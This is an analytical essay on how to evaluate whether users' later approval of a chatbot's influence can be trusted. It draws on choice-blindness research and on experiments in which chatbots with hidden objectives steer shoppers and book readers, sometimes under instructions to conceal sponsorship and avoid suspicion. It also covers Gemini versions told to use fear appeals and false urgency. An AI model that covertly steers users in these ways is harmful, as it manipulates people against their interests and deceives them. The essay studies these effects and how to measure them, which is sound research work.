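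Something similar may have happened to the 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026. The analysts used an AI coding agent to evaluate a policy. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

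Someone who finds an argument convincing will normally give it without saying where it came from, so leaving the agent out of a justification is not the same as denying its influence. But anyone who read only these justifications would have thought the agent hardly mattered.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by randomly assigning shoppers to a slanted or a neutral chatbot and asking what they considered, rather than what caused their choices. Comparing the two groups then gives the chatbot's effect. If shoppers who used the slanted chatbot mention noise far more often, it has given some of them a reason, whether or not they know it. The comparison doesn't show which shoppers got that reason from the chatbot and which already had it.

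### Defending a choice that somebody else made

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants reported the swap in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and in most of the others they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

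In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues used the method in a supermarket. Customers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the customers sampled their choice again and explained it. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches.

Some people probably notice a swap and say nothing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of 87 adolescents detected a swap at the time, but more than half did so when questioned later, though some of them may only have worked it out when asked. When younger participants chose between toys, at least half detected the swap immediately. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also gives evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people register some swaps they do not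 report.

These experiments show how easily people produce reasons, but not that the shopper invented hers. The evaluator could use the same method to measure how much shoppers' approval depends on what they chose. A small random group of shoppers would see an order confirmation for the grinder they had turned down, then say how happy they were with their choice. Suppose 85% of shoppers are happy when they see their real choice and 60% are happy when they see the other grinder. Most of the approval would then have little to do with which grinder they picked.

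The evaluator would have to correct the order immediately afterwards and leave these shoppers out of every later measure. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites studies in which false outcomes changed people's later preferences, so the swap could itself influence the shoppers. The swap also can't distinguish shoppers who like both grinders from those who will defend anything they seem to have chosen.

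### When the influence has changed the standard

Suppose the shopper knows what she chose, understands the debriefing and honestly approves. Her approval may still be a product of the chatbot. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a user judges an influence or its result, she relies on some standard, such as how much a quiet grinder is worth to her or how much a shop may leave out.
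2. An AI system can change that standard as well as her choice.
3. If it has done so, her judgement depends partly on the influence she is judging.
4. She might then approve of something that she would have rejected by her earlier standard.
5. Her approval therefore does not show, by itself, that the influence was acceptable to her on her own terms.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any false beliefs. The shopper scores both grinders out of 10 on three criteria. Before the chat she cares mostly about price, but the chatbot talks so much about noise that quietness becomes far more important to her.

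| | Promoted grinder | Rival | Weight before the chat | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 9 | 50% | 20% |
| Grind quality | 7 | 7 | 40% | 40% |
| Quietness | 9 | 4 | 10% | 40% |

The rival grinder scores 7.7 to the promoted grinder's 5.7 under her original weights, but the promoted grinder wins by 7.2 to 6.2 under her new ones. A debriefing that only corrected her facts would change none of these scores, and she would sincerely say that she had bought the better grinder.

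The evidence on whether AI systems change people's standards is so far indirect. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested three AI advisers on 233 people. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a later version of the paper in September 2026. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

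One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, which awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two inferior ones and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the published version, reports that the hidden objective raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8 times. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

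Most participants nevertheless called their adviser helpful. Nobody had asked them about ulterior motives, but some mentioned them anyway.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: called it helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: called it helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
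| Emotional problems: mentioned ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

With about 39 people in each group, most of the differences in helpfulness could be due to chance. For purchases, the 19-point gap between the neutral adviser and the one with tactics is probably real, so satisfaction gave some information. But if 87% of a company's users called its adviser helpful, the company would have little reason to suspect that the adviser was steering them towards a bad product.

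Participants gave these ratings before the debriefing, so the ratings are not endorsements. They fit the argument about standards but don't establish it. Someone who has come to prefer an option will tend to find the adviser that recommended it helpful. But the researchers wrote the needs and budget into each scenario and recorded how people rated the options, so a participant may have kept the same standard throughout and been misled about which product met it. The decisions were also hypothetical.

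People can be satisfied with a bad result because they can't see the alternative. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods on behalf of volunteers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by the weaker model got clearly worse prices but rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as people with the stronger model did (4.05).

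There is better evidence that people lose track of their earlier opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high-school students' views on many issues, including busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the opposite case. Most of those who had supported busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked. Those who had supported busing remembered, on average, having been against it, and no student reported a change of mind. If the chatbot has changed the shopper's standard, she may likewise believe that she always cared about noise.

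Not every change in a person's standards discredits their later approval. A music teacher changes what a pupil listens for, but that is no reason to dismiss the pupil's gratitude. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses larger changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Having a child, for example, may alter what a person values so much that it is unclear whether her earlier or later preferences should decide if she chose well. The teacher's influence is acceptable probably because the pupil can examine the new standard and try it out on music the teacher didn't choose. The shopper could also examine and test the new standard if the chatbot had explained when noise matters and how loud each grinder is.

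The argument applies only partly, or not at all, to some later judgements. If the chatbot pushed the shopper towards approval and she objects anyway, its influence probably didn't cause her objection. An informed objection is therefore usually stronger evidence than informed approval. She may also be judging by a standard that the chatbot hasn't affected. A five-minute chat about grinders probably hasn't changed what she thinks about undisclosed commissions, though a companion chatbot that someone has used for a year could have changed that person's standards considerably.

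An evaluator can test this by asking shoppers from the slanted and neutral groups, before any debriefing, how much they care about noise and how acceptable they find sales commissions. If the slanted group cares more about noise but the two groups view commissions alike, the slanted group's approval of the grinder is suspect, though its opinions about the commission may still be usable. Such a test can't completely rule out the slant's influence on a judgement, because the evaluator can check only the standards they think to ask about.

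### Old standards and outside judges

An evaluator who records the shopper's standards before the chat can compare them with her later judgement. The shopper could divide 100 points between price, grind quality and quietness, then see her original answer again after the debriefing. If she first gave quietness 10 points and now gives it 40, she can say which figure she wants to rely on.

Her older standard is not necessarily the right one. She may have learned something true, such as how far the noise of a grinder carries in a small flat. She may also have had no clear standard until the evaluator asked for one, and being asked could make her stick to an answer she had just made up. If users of the neutral chatbot raise quietness from 10 points to 15 and users of the slanted one raise it to 40, learning about grinders in general probably explains only a small part of the larger increase.

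Another safeguard is to use judges who never talked to the chatbot. They can read the transcript and the retailer's instructions, then say which grinder they would choose and whether the influence was acceptable. The chatbot can't have changed their standards through a conversation, although its wording may still persuade them when they read it. To limit this, they could judge from a plain list of facts instead.

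Outside judges, however, may not share the shopper's standards. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the observers had seen 100 of a person's choices and were still less accurate than that person about what mattered to her. The judges would do better if they used the standards the shopper held before the chat. Even then, they would be judging which choice suits her, and their verdict can't replace her endorsement. They also don't know more about psychological causes than she does, as the students who wrongly predicted the effect of the Updike passage showed.

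### Being glad to have taken part

After his obedience experiments with fake electric shocks, Milgram sent the participants a questionnaire and a report on the research. In a 1964 reply to his critic Diana Baumrind, he wrote that 92% had returned the questionnaire and that 84% of these were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral, and about 1% were sorry. Even if everyone who did not return it had been sorry, 77% of all participants would have been glad. Those who had obeyed to the end were as glad as those who had refused.

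Milgram took this as evidence that participants found the experiments acceptable. But someone who thinks he has tortured a stranger for no good reason will want to find one. This is an extreme case of self-justification, which also seems to affect minor choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like the options they chose more and the options they rejected less, though some researchers dispute this.

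Participants may also have wanted to please Milgram, whose report had just explained the importance of what they had done. He had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire without reading the report. Reading it could have changed the answers considerably, since in Ring and colleagues' later version of the experiment, regret was about ten times as common among participants who received no explanation as among those who did.

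Gina Perry, in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), used Milgram's archive and interviews with former participants to challenge his account. She found that many had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake, and some were still upset decades later. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *Happy to Have Been of Service* (2015), accept that most participants were happy, but argue that this was because Milgram had convinced them they were contributing to worthwhile science. They consider this a bigger ethical problem than the stress, because it taught people to justify harming others. If they are right, the survey measured approval that the experiment and its explanation had helped to create.

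People have less reason to give a merely polite answer when money is at stake. Instead of asking whether the shopper is glad she bought the grinder, the evaluator could offer her the rival and $10 in exchange for it. If she refuses, she probably prefers the promoted grinder, though she may just find an exchange a nuisance. Her refusal won't show whether the chatbot created the preference, because people will pay for things that someone has talked them into wanting. Opinions about the chatbot's methods are harder to test this way, although shoppers could choose between the slanted chatbot and a neutral one for their next purchase.

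Someone with no connection to the shop or the researchers could ask her a month later whether she would buy the grinder again. By then she will know how well it works and will have had time to get over any embarrassment, but she may have forgotten the chat, grown attached to the grinder, or read something else about it. People who felt badly treated may not reply. Delay doesn't remove self-justification either, since Milgram's questionnaire reached many participants months after they had taken part.

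### "Others, but not me"

People tend to think that persuasion works better on others than on themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier example from an experiment in which participants took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. Those who could blame the pill for their symptoms tolerated four times as much electric current as those who could blame only the shocks. Only 3 of 12 participants said they had blamed the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically said that many people probably reasoned that way but that they had not.

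*The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) tested whether people can tell how much their own opinions have changed. Students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then rated their own and their classmates' current opinions and estimated what those opinions had been before the reading. A comparison group gave ratings without reading the theories. The readers judged the change in their classmates' opinions accurately but underestimated the change in their own.

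When users don't notice a chatbot's influence, their approval of it can be as unreliable as their reports of being influenced. A shopper who thinks the chatbot had no effect on her may call it harmless for that reason, and an evaluator would be mistaken to count her answer as an endorsement of its influence. It would be better to ask whether she would still find the chatbot acceptable if it had changed her choice.

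The randomised experiment can also show the minimum number of people whose answers must be wrong. In the earlier example, the slanted chatbot raised purchases of the promoted grinder from 20% to 50%, so it must have changed the choice of at least 30 shoppers in every 100. If only 10 in 100 say that it changed their choice, at least 20 are either mistaken or unwilling to admit it. The calculation can't identify those 20, so it doesn't justify telling a particular shopper that she is wrong about herself.

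### Anger that looks like rejection

The errors described so far mostly make an influence look more welcome or less powerful than it was, but anger can do the opposite. A shopper who learns about the commission may return a grinder she still likes because she doesn't want the retailer to profit from deceiving her. Her anger, like that of the Reddit users, is better evidence about the process than about the choice.

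Distrust can also spread to messages that had nothing to do with the deception. In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Darke and Ritchie found that people misled by one advertisement became more distrustful of later ones, including those from other companies. A debriefed shopper might reject every recommendation the chatbot made, good or bad.

Offering her the same grinder from another shop at the same price can separate her objection to the retailer from her opinion of the grinder. If she takes it, she was rejecting the retailer. If she prefers the rival grinder, she has probably changed her mind about the product, although she may also object to the brand because its manufacturer paid the commission.

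A sham disclosure tells some users about an influence that never occurred. The evaluator takes a random group of shoppers who used the neutral chatbot, tells them the chatbot had instructions to favour one grinder, then lets them choose again. For comparison, another group that used the neutral chatbot gets the usual truthful debriefing. The figures below are invented.

| Group | First choice | Second choice |
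|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot, true disclosure | 50% | 35% |
| Neutral chatbot, sham disclosure | 20% | 14% |
| Neutral chatbot, truthful debriefing | 20% | 20% |

After being told that the chatbot was slanted, 30% of the buyers gave up the promoted grinder, both in the group where this was true and in the group where it was false. Much of the rejection may therefore come from being told about manipulation, whether or not it happened. If only 5% had given up the grinder after the sham disclosure, the 30% in the slanted group would be much better evidence that people were rejecting what the chatbot had done to them.

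The comparison is imperfect because the buyers in the two groups differ. Most buyers who used the slanted chatbot bought the grinder because of the chatbot, and may have had weaker reasons to keep it than people who chose it unprompted. Shoppers who hear a sham disclosure may also reinterpret an innocent remark about noise as a sales trick. The evaluator could count how many "remember" a slant that was not there, to judge how far to trust such memories in the other group.

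A sham disclosure is also a lie that accuses a retailer of something it did not do to that shopper. The evaluator has to correct the lie promptly, and some people may still distrust the chatbot afterwards. Sham disclosures therefore seem best suited to small studies with an invented shop.

### What people can still report

The arguments against relying on later answers mostly concern using them to establish causes. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that people who are often wrong about why they feel or do something may still be right about what they feel or do. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction in 1977 and accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

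So the shopper is a good source on whether she is angry, whether she now wants her money back, and which of the chatbot's methods she objects to. She can usually say what she chose and often what she considered. If she has understood the debriefing, she can also say what she wants the chatbot to do next time, such as listing a fault for every grinder or for none. A retailer can act on that request without knowing how much the chatbot influenced her.

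Later answers are also more useful when the evaluator compares groups. Suppose that after a truthful debriefing, 30% of buyers who used the slanted chatbot want to return the promoted grinder, compared with 5% of buyers who used the neutral one. Some people in both groups will be too polite to complain, so the 30% may be an underestimate. But politeness alone would not produce the 25-point difference, and the retailer would have good reason to offer refunds.

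## A worked case: chatbots that promoted sponsored books

In January and February 2026, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University ran an experiment much like the grinder study, but with books. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes how 2,012 Americans chose a book while a search page or a chatbot promoted some titles over others. The researchers measured what people noticed, told some of them about the promotion, and let everyone reconsider after a debriefing. Few studies of AI influence have done all three, so this one is a good test of what an evaluator can conclude from real data.

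### The task and the five groups

The participants were regular ebook readers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the study.)

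The system picked a random fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were as good, on average, as the others the system found for each request, and about 20% of people would have chosen one without any promotion.

| Group | People | How the system promoted sponsored books | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 402 | Put them at the top of each results page | Nothing |
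| Neutral chat | 403 | Listed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | Nothing |
| Persuasion | 404 | Listed them first; the chatbot had instructions to push them strongly | Nothing |
| Labelled persuasion | 400 | The same | A warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | The chatbot had instructions to push them without arousing suspicion | Nothing |

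The ordinary persuasion chatbot was also instructed never to reveal that a book was sponsored, so it wasn't open about its aim. But it was told not to be afraid of being explicit, while the concealed version had to be subtle and keep its descriptions similar in length.

Each participant in the chat groups talked to one of five AI models, all among the most capable at the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. In the persuasion group, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but each group had only about 80 people per model, so the study could have missed fairly large differences.

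### How the chatbots changed people's choices

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% |

The neutral chat is the right comparison for the persuasion group because it had the same layout and order of books. The 34.4-point difference between the two groups is the effect of the instructions to persuade, which users weren't told about. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between search and neutral chat could easily be due to chance.

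Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots described the books. In the persuasion group, the chatbots almost always used superlatives or emotional language for the sponsored book and seldom for the others. They added caveats or warnings to the unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare.

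People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had been more discouraging about the alternatives, and this link was stronger than the one for any kind of praise. It may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, and a hesitant reader might have prompted them to give more caveats. But if discouraging remarks about the alternatives accounted for much of the chatbots' influence, a "Sponsored" label was in the wrong place to reveal it, because it appeared beside the promoted book and the caveats were about books that had no label.

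### What people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then looked at a list of every book the system had recommended to them and picked the ones it had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of the picked books that were sponsored. Someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and anyone who had reported no bias scored zero.

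The average score therefore combines two quite different things, which the paper also reports separately:

| Group | Reported any bias | Accuracy among those who did | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

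Most people in the persuasion group reported no bias, but those who reported it usually picked the right books. In the search group, people who reported bias did little better than the 20% they would have got by guessing.

The neutral chat group gives a rough false-alarm rate for noticing persuasion. In that group, 10.7% reported bias even though the chatbot wasn't arguing for anything, so the 22.3% in the persuasion group overstates how well people detected persuasion. Together, the two rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.5. For concealed persuasion, d-prime is only about 0.2, and the difference from the neutral chat could be due to chance. However, a few of the false alarms may have been correct, because the neutral chatbot did list sponsored books first.

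The detection score also doesn't count sponsored books that people missed. A participant who made three requests saw three sponsored books, and would score 100% for picking out just one.

Because sponsorship was random, the results give a minimum for how many people were influenced without reporting it. Only 20% would have chosen a sponsored book without promotion, so the promotion must have changed the choices of at least 41 in every 100 people in the persuasion group. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias, so at least 19 in 100 were steered without reporting it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6 in 100 for concealed persuasion. The real numbers are probably higher, because some people who reported bias will have chosen an unsponsored book.

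The persuasion did not show up in satisfaction ratings. People rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one, and they were about equally confident that their book would suit them.

The labelled group's answers are the hardest to interpret. The 60% who answered "no" to the question about bias never got the chance to identify any books. Some of them could have seen every label and still answered "no", perhaps because they thought a chatbot that labels its advertisements isn't biased. The survey therefore doesn't establish Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that nearly two in three of the group failed to identify the promoted books despite the warning and the labels. The 35.1% who did identify them are better read as a minimum for the share who knew which books were sponsored.

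Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem in their political experiment by asking people directly whether they had seen the label. The book study needed to ask every participant a similar question, such as "Which of these books had a 'Sponsored' label?", and then ask whether the chatbot had tried to influence their choice.

### The missing fourth group

The label and warning lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. This 5.7-point fall doesn't measure how much of the chatbot's influence the disclosure removed, because no group saw the label and warning with a neutral chatbot. Without that group, nobody can calculate the told effect:

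| | Nobody told | Everybody told |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| No persuasion | 26.8% | Not measured |
| Effect of persuasion | 34.4 points | Unknown |

Three invented values for the missing group show how much depends on it:

| Sponsored choices with labels but no persuasion | Told effect | Share of the effect that depended on people not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40.5 points | −18% |
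| 26.8% | 28.7 points | 17% |
| 35% | 20.5 points | 40% |

In the first row, the label discourages people from choosing a sponsored book, but the chatbot persuades them to choose one anyway, so its persuasion has a larger effect when people know about the sponsorship. In the last row, the label attracts people to sponsored books, and much of the chatbot's own influence disappears.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes a field experiment that makes the last row more plausible. In the experiment, 265,975 people saw restaurant listings on their phones through the restaurant-search service Zomato. The listings were identical except that some were labeled as advertisements, and the label made the restaurants more appealing. Labels may work differently for books recommended by a chatbot, but an evaluator can't assume that a label alone lowers sales.

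Even if the label had no effect without persuasion, the result would be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.7-point difference runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. If the other figures were exact, between −3% and 37% of the effect would depend on people not knowing the books were sponsored. The fall was not statistically significant, but the disclosure may have removed more than a third of the chatbot's influence.

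The comparison between the two persuasion groups is less clean because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to them. They ran the unlabelled group in January and the labelled one in February, in separate studies. They recruited both groups in the same way, about two weeks apart, so a large difference between the participants is unlikely.

The labelled chatbot was also instructed to disclose sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book outside the labelled list. It otherwise used nearly the same tactics, and the measured differences in tactics explained almost none of the fall in sponsored choices. But it sometimes used the disclosure as a selling point, presenting a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality.

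### What concealment cost

Telling the chatbot to avoid suspicion lowered the detection score from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. A company that cared only about selling sponsored books would have done better with the blatant version. The concealed version might still appeal to a company that feared exposure, because its rate of sponsored choices was about 14 percentage points higher than the neutral chat's.

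Measured against the neutral chat, the concealed chatbot had 40% of the ordinary persuader's effect on choices and 41% of its effect on the detection score. On these figures, concealment made the chatbot harder to detect mainly by making it less persuasive, but two versions of one chatbot are too few to establish a general rule.

The concealed persuader treated sponsored and unsponsored books more evenly than the ordinary persuader did. The ordinary persuader wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, while the concealed version wrote 29 more. The concealed version gave flat descriptions to unsponsored books 8 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, compared with 42 points for the ordinary persuader. Differences in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the gap in sponsored choices between the two groups. These differences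 may also have made the ordinary persuader's promotion easier to notice, but the researchers related them only to what people chose, not to what they noticed.

### The book or a dollar

Everyone then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. The paper calls the share who kept their book the "sales rate". Concealment did not lower this rate, which was 38.2% after concealed persuasion and 37.6% after ordinary persuasion. It was 38.7% for labelled persuasion, 33.1% for search and 30.3% for neutral chat. None of the differences was significant after correction.

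Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction", since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have given up their books more readily. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, stating that this one outcome did not decline significantly.

The cautious reading is better. More than 60% of people in the persuasion group preferred a dollar to the book, which doesn't suggest strong conviction. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from well-rated titles that roughly matched each request, so people steered towards one may have lost little. A retailer that promoted its most profitable products might steer people towards worse ones, and this result doesn't show how willingly people would keep those.

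The researchers next revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, then offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, 3.2 in the neutral chat group and about 5 in each persuasion group. These percentages include the majority who had already taken the dollar and so had no book to give up. The paper's counts of people who switched make it possible to calculate how many of those who had first kept their book then gave it up:

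| Group | First kept the book | Then gave it up | Share who gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 | 10 | 8% |
| Neutral chat | 122 | 14 | 11% |
| Persuasion | 152 | 26 | 17% |
| Labelled persuasion | 155 | 23 | 15% |
| Concealed persuasion | 154 | 24 | 16% |

Across the three persuasion groups, about one in six people gave up a book they had just decided to keep. This is clearly more than in the search group, but the difference from the neutral chat group could easily be due to chance. The debriefing may therefore have put people off for a reason other than the persuasion, such as learning that a chatbot had been part of a study of manipulation. No group chose again without a debriefing, so it is also unknown how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

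A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't separate people who chose sponsored books from people who didn't. In the persuasion group, about four in ten had chosen an unsponsored book. They learned from the debriefing that the chatbot had been promoting other books, which gave them little reason to give up the one they had picked.

If everyone who gave up a book had a sponsored one, and people first kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, then about 93 of the 152 people who first kept a book in the persuasion group would have had a sponsored one, and 28% of those 93 would have given it up. The rate would be 38% for concealed persuasion and 43% for the neutral chat, which would reverse the order of the groups. This assumption is extreme, but it is consistent with the published averages. The researchers recorded which book each person chose and whether they kept it, so they could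 calculate separate rates for sponsored and unsponsored books without a new experiment.

The clearest way to measure how much of the chatbot's effect survived the debriefing would be to count the sponsored books that people still kept afterward, per 100 people in each group. Comparing only the people who chose sponsored books could mislead, because the persuasive chatbot talked many people into choosing one when they would otherwise have chosen a different book. Counting across the whole group avoids that problem.

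A dollar is also an odd alternative to offer. Someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice probably wants one of the books it discouraged her from choosing, but that wasn't an option in the experiment. She might keep the sponsored book because she would rather have something to read than $1.

### Why the warning did not prevent second thoughts

People in the labelled group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, yet after the debriefing they gave up their books about as often as people who hadn't known. If the debriefing had only repeated the warning, it should have changed few minds in this group.

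Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels because it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. This seems likely, since neither the label nor the warning disclosed that the chatbot was talking down the other books. A similar difference may explain why the chatbot's instructions mattered to people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment but a label identifying it as an AI did not.

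Some people may also have forgotten the warning or never taken it in. Others may have reacted to the word "manipulation" or tried to do what they thought the researchers wanted. The neutral chat group's reaction makes this more plausible, because its chatbot had not tried to persuade anyone. Salvi and colleagues describe the second thoughts as reactance, but they did not ask people how they felt or why they had switched.

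It is also not certain that warned and unwarned people reacted alike. The share giving up their book was about 2 points lower in the labelled group than in the ordinary persuasion group, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The warning could therefore have prevented more than half of these changes of mind, or caused a few extra.

### Verdicts and missing groups

In the experiment, instructions to persuade had a large effect on which books people chose, and most people who had not been told about the promotion reported no bias. Despite this warning and label, most people chose a sponsored book.

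It can't show whether the influence depended on people not knowing about it. Under the verdict table for the grinder study, the result is "undecided" because the effect on people who were told is missing and the survey did not establish how many of them had noticed the persuasion.

The data also don't establish whether participants endorsed the chatbot's influence. Most people who had kept their book continued to keep it, which is weak evidence that they approved of the choice, but they weren't asked whether they approved of the chatbot's methods or its aim. All participants had told Prolific they were willing to join studies involving deception, so they may have been more forgiving than ordinary shoppers.

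A follow-up could settle most of this with a few changes:

| What is unknown | What the researchers could add |
|---|---|
| The told effect | A group with the warning and labels but a neutral chatbot, run at the same time as the others |
| Whether a fuller disclosure would work better | A warning that quotes the chatbot's instructions and says that it may talk down other books |
| Whether people noticed the labels and the persuasion | Separate questions about each, put to everyone |
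| Whether the debriefing itself puts people off | A persuasion group that reads something unrelated before choosing again |
| Whether people would have preferred another book | A second choice among all the recommended books, with neutral descriptions |
| Whether people accept the influence | Separate questions about the chatbot's methods and its aim, after the debriefing |

The first addition matters most, but with 400 more people, the estimate of how much disclosure reduced the 34-point effect would still have a margin of error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect the effect of a warning that halved the chatbot's influence, but not one that cut it by a fifth. Halving the margin would take about 1,600 people in each of the four groups.

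## Testing models before release and meeting legal standards

The book experiment took more than 2,000 people, and a precise follow-up would take several thousand more. A developer about to release a new model will want cheaper tests that don't put customers at risk. The usual ones give different kinds of evidence about covertness:

| Test before release | What it can show about covertness |
|---|---|
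| Reading the model's instructions and training rewards | Whether it has a hidden objective, or a reason to acquire one |
| Having another AI model grade its conversations | Whether its replies contain known tactics or leave out relevant facts |
| Letting it talk to simulated users | How it treats trusting and suspicious people |
| Asking the model to describe its own influence | Whether it would disclose the influence, and whether it expects objections |
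| An experiment with paid participants | What people notice, choose and approve of |

Only the last of these involves people who could fail to notice an influence, so the others can show that a model is hiding something but not whether it succeeds.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model. The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

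Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants then exchanged at least five messages with a version of Gemini that had a hidden objective, such as getting them to put more into the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. Another third talked to a version with a hidden objective and instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

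Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to use part of their bonus payment to act on it, for example by investing the money or donating it to a campaign group. The funds, health supplements and campaign groups were all invented.

The percentages below come from the paper's counts. "Switched" refers only to people who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and manipulative cues |
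|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance, where the odds of switching funds were more than three times as high after a chat as after reading the cards. In policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version with manipulative instructions persuaded more people to switch than the cards did. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

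These figures don't isolate the effect of the hidden objective, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a conversation may have helped people engage with the funds' technical details in a way the cards did not. The cards were also one-sided, so they don't show what people would have chosen after reading balanced information.

The researchers then used a model judge, a language model that grades text, to look for eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the other version, yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds. Some cues, such as turning people against another group, were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude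 that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

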